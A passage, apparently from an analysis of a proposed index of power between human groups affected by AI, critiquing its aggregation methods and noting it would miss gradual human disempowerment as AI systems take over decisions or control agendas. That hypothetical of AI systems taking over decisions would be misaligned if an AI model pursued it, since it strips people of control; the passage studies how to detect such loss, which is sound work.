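| Degree | How much it changes the probability of those actions |
| Cost of exerting power | What the attempt costs the group itself |
| Cost of complying | What going along with it costs the other group |

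Four groups have twelve one-way relationships, so with six scores for each, a full set would contain 72 values. The designers haven't chosen a rule for combining them and warn that the dimensions may not be comparable. Their framework allows either separate comparisons or a combined score.

Under the proposal, experts would settle the details through the Delphi method, which uses repeated rounds of anonymous questions and feedback until the answers stabilise. The proposed questions cover the groups, dimensions, indicators, data, format of the results and whether the measures are comparable, but not which weights or aggregation rule to use. The organising team would deal with those afterwards, following the steps in the OECD handbook. It would be safer to ask the experts at the start whether more resources should be allowed to make up for less effect, since a simple average would otherwise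 allow this by default.

Degree is the dimension closest to human influence, because it measures whether a group can change what happens. Suppose civil society's power over the technology sector starts at 0.60 on all six dimensions, with the two costs scaled so that a higher score means more power. Campaign groups then raise more money and bring more lawsuits, which lifts bases and means to 0.75 each, but their effect on companies' decisions halves, which lowers degree to 0.30. The average stays at 0.60. It would fall only to 0.55 if degree dropped to zero, even though a group that can't change anything has no power, whatever its budget. The index should therefore report degree separately or make it a condition for a favourable score.

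A measure of disparity could also miss a loss that all people share. Suppose the four groups have overall power scores of 0.80, 0.60, 0.40 and 0.20, with civil society lowest, and the index takes the average gap between each pair. The result is 0.33. If AI systems take over so many decisions that every group's power halves, the average gap falls to 0.17. The index would show power becoming more equal, although the public had lost half of its already limited power. Ratios wouldn't reveal the loss either, because they would stay the same.

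The designers define influence as a relation among human actors, so AI systems can't appear in the index as holders of power. This definition suits their purpose of finding out which people and organisations gain from AI. To detect the disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe, the index would need either AI systems as a fifth group or a published level of power for each human group, in addition to the gaps between groups.

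The civil society group includes both the general public and organised campaign groups, so a few well-funded organisations could raise its score while ordinary people lost influence. The designers acknowledge that none of their groups is uniform and leave the final division to the experts. The framework initially focuses on power that one group exercises over another, so it could also miss agenda control by AI systems, though the designers note that it could be expanded to include this.

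Even a perfectly measured total would be hard to interpret as good or bad news. The designers aren't aiming for equal power, because they think governments, for example, should have more power over regulation than technology companies. So a rise in disparity could mean that a regulator has gained the authority it needs or that a company has escaped control.

They plan to publish a profile of each group, scores for every pair of groups, and a written report. Outsiders could then compare directions and see, for instance, that civil society's resources had grown while its effect on companies had shrunk.
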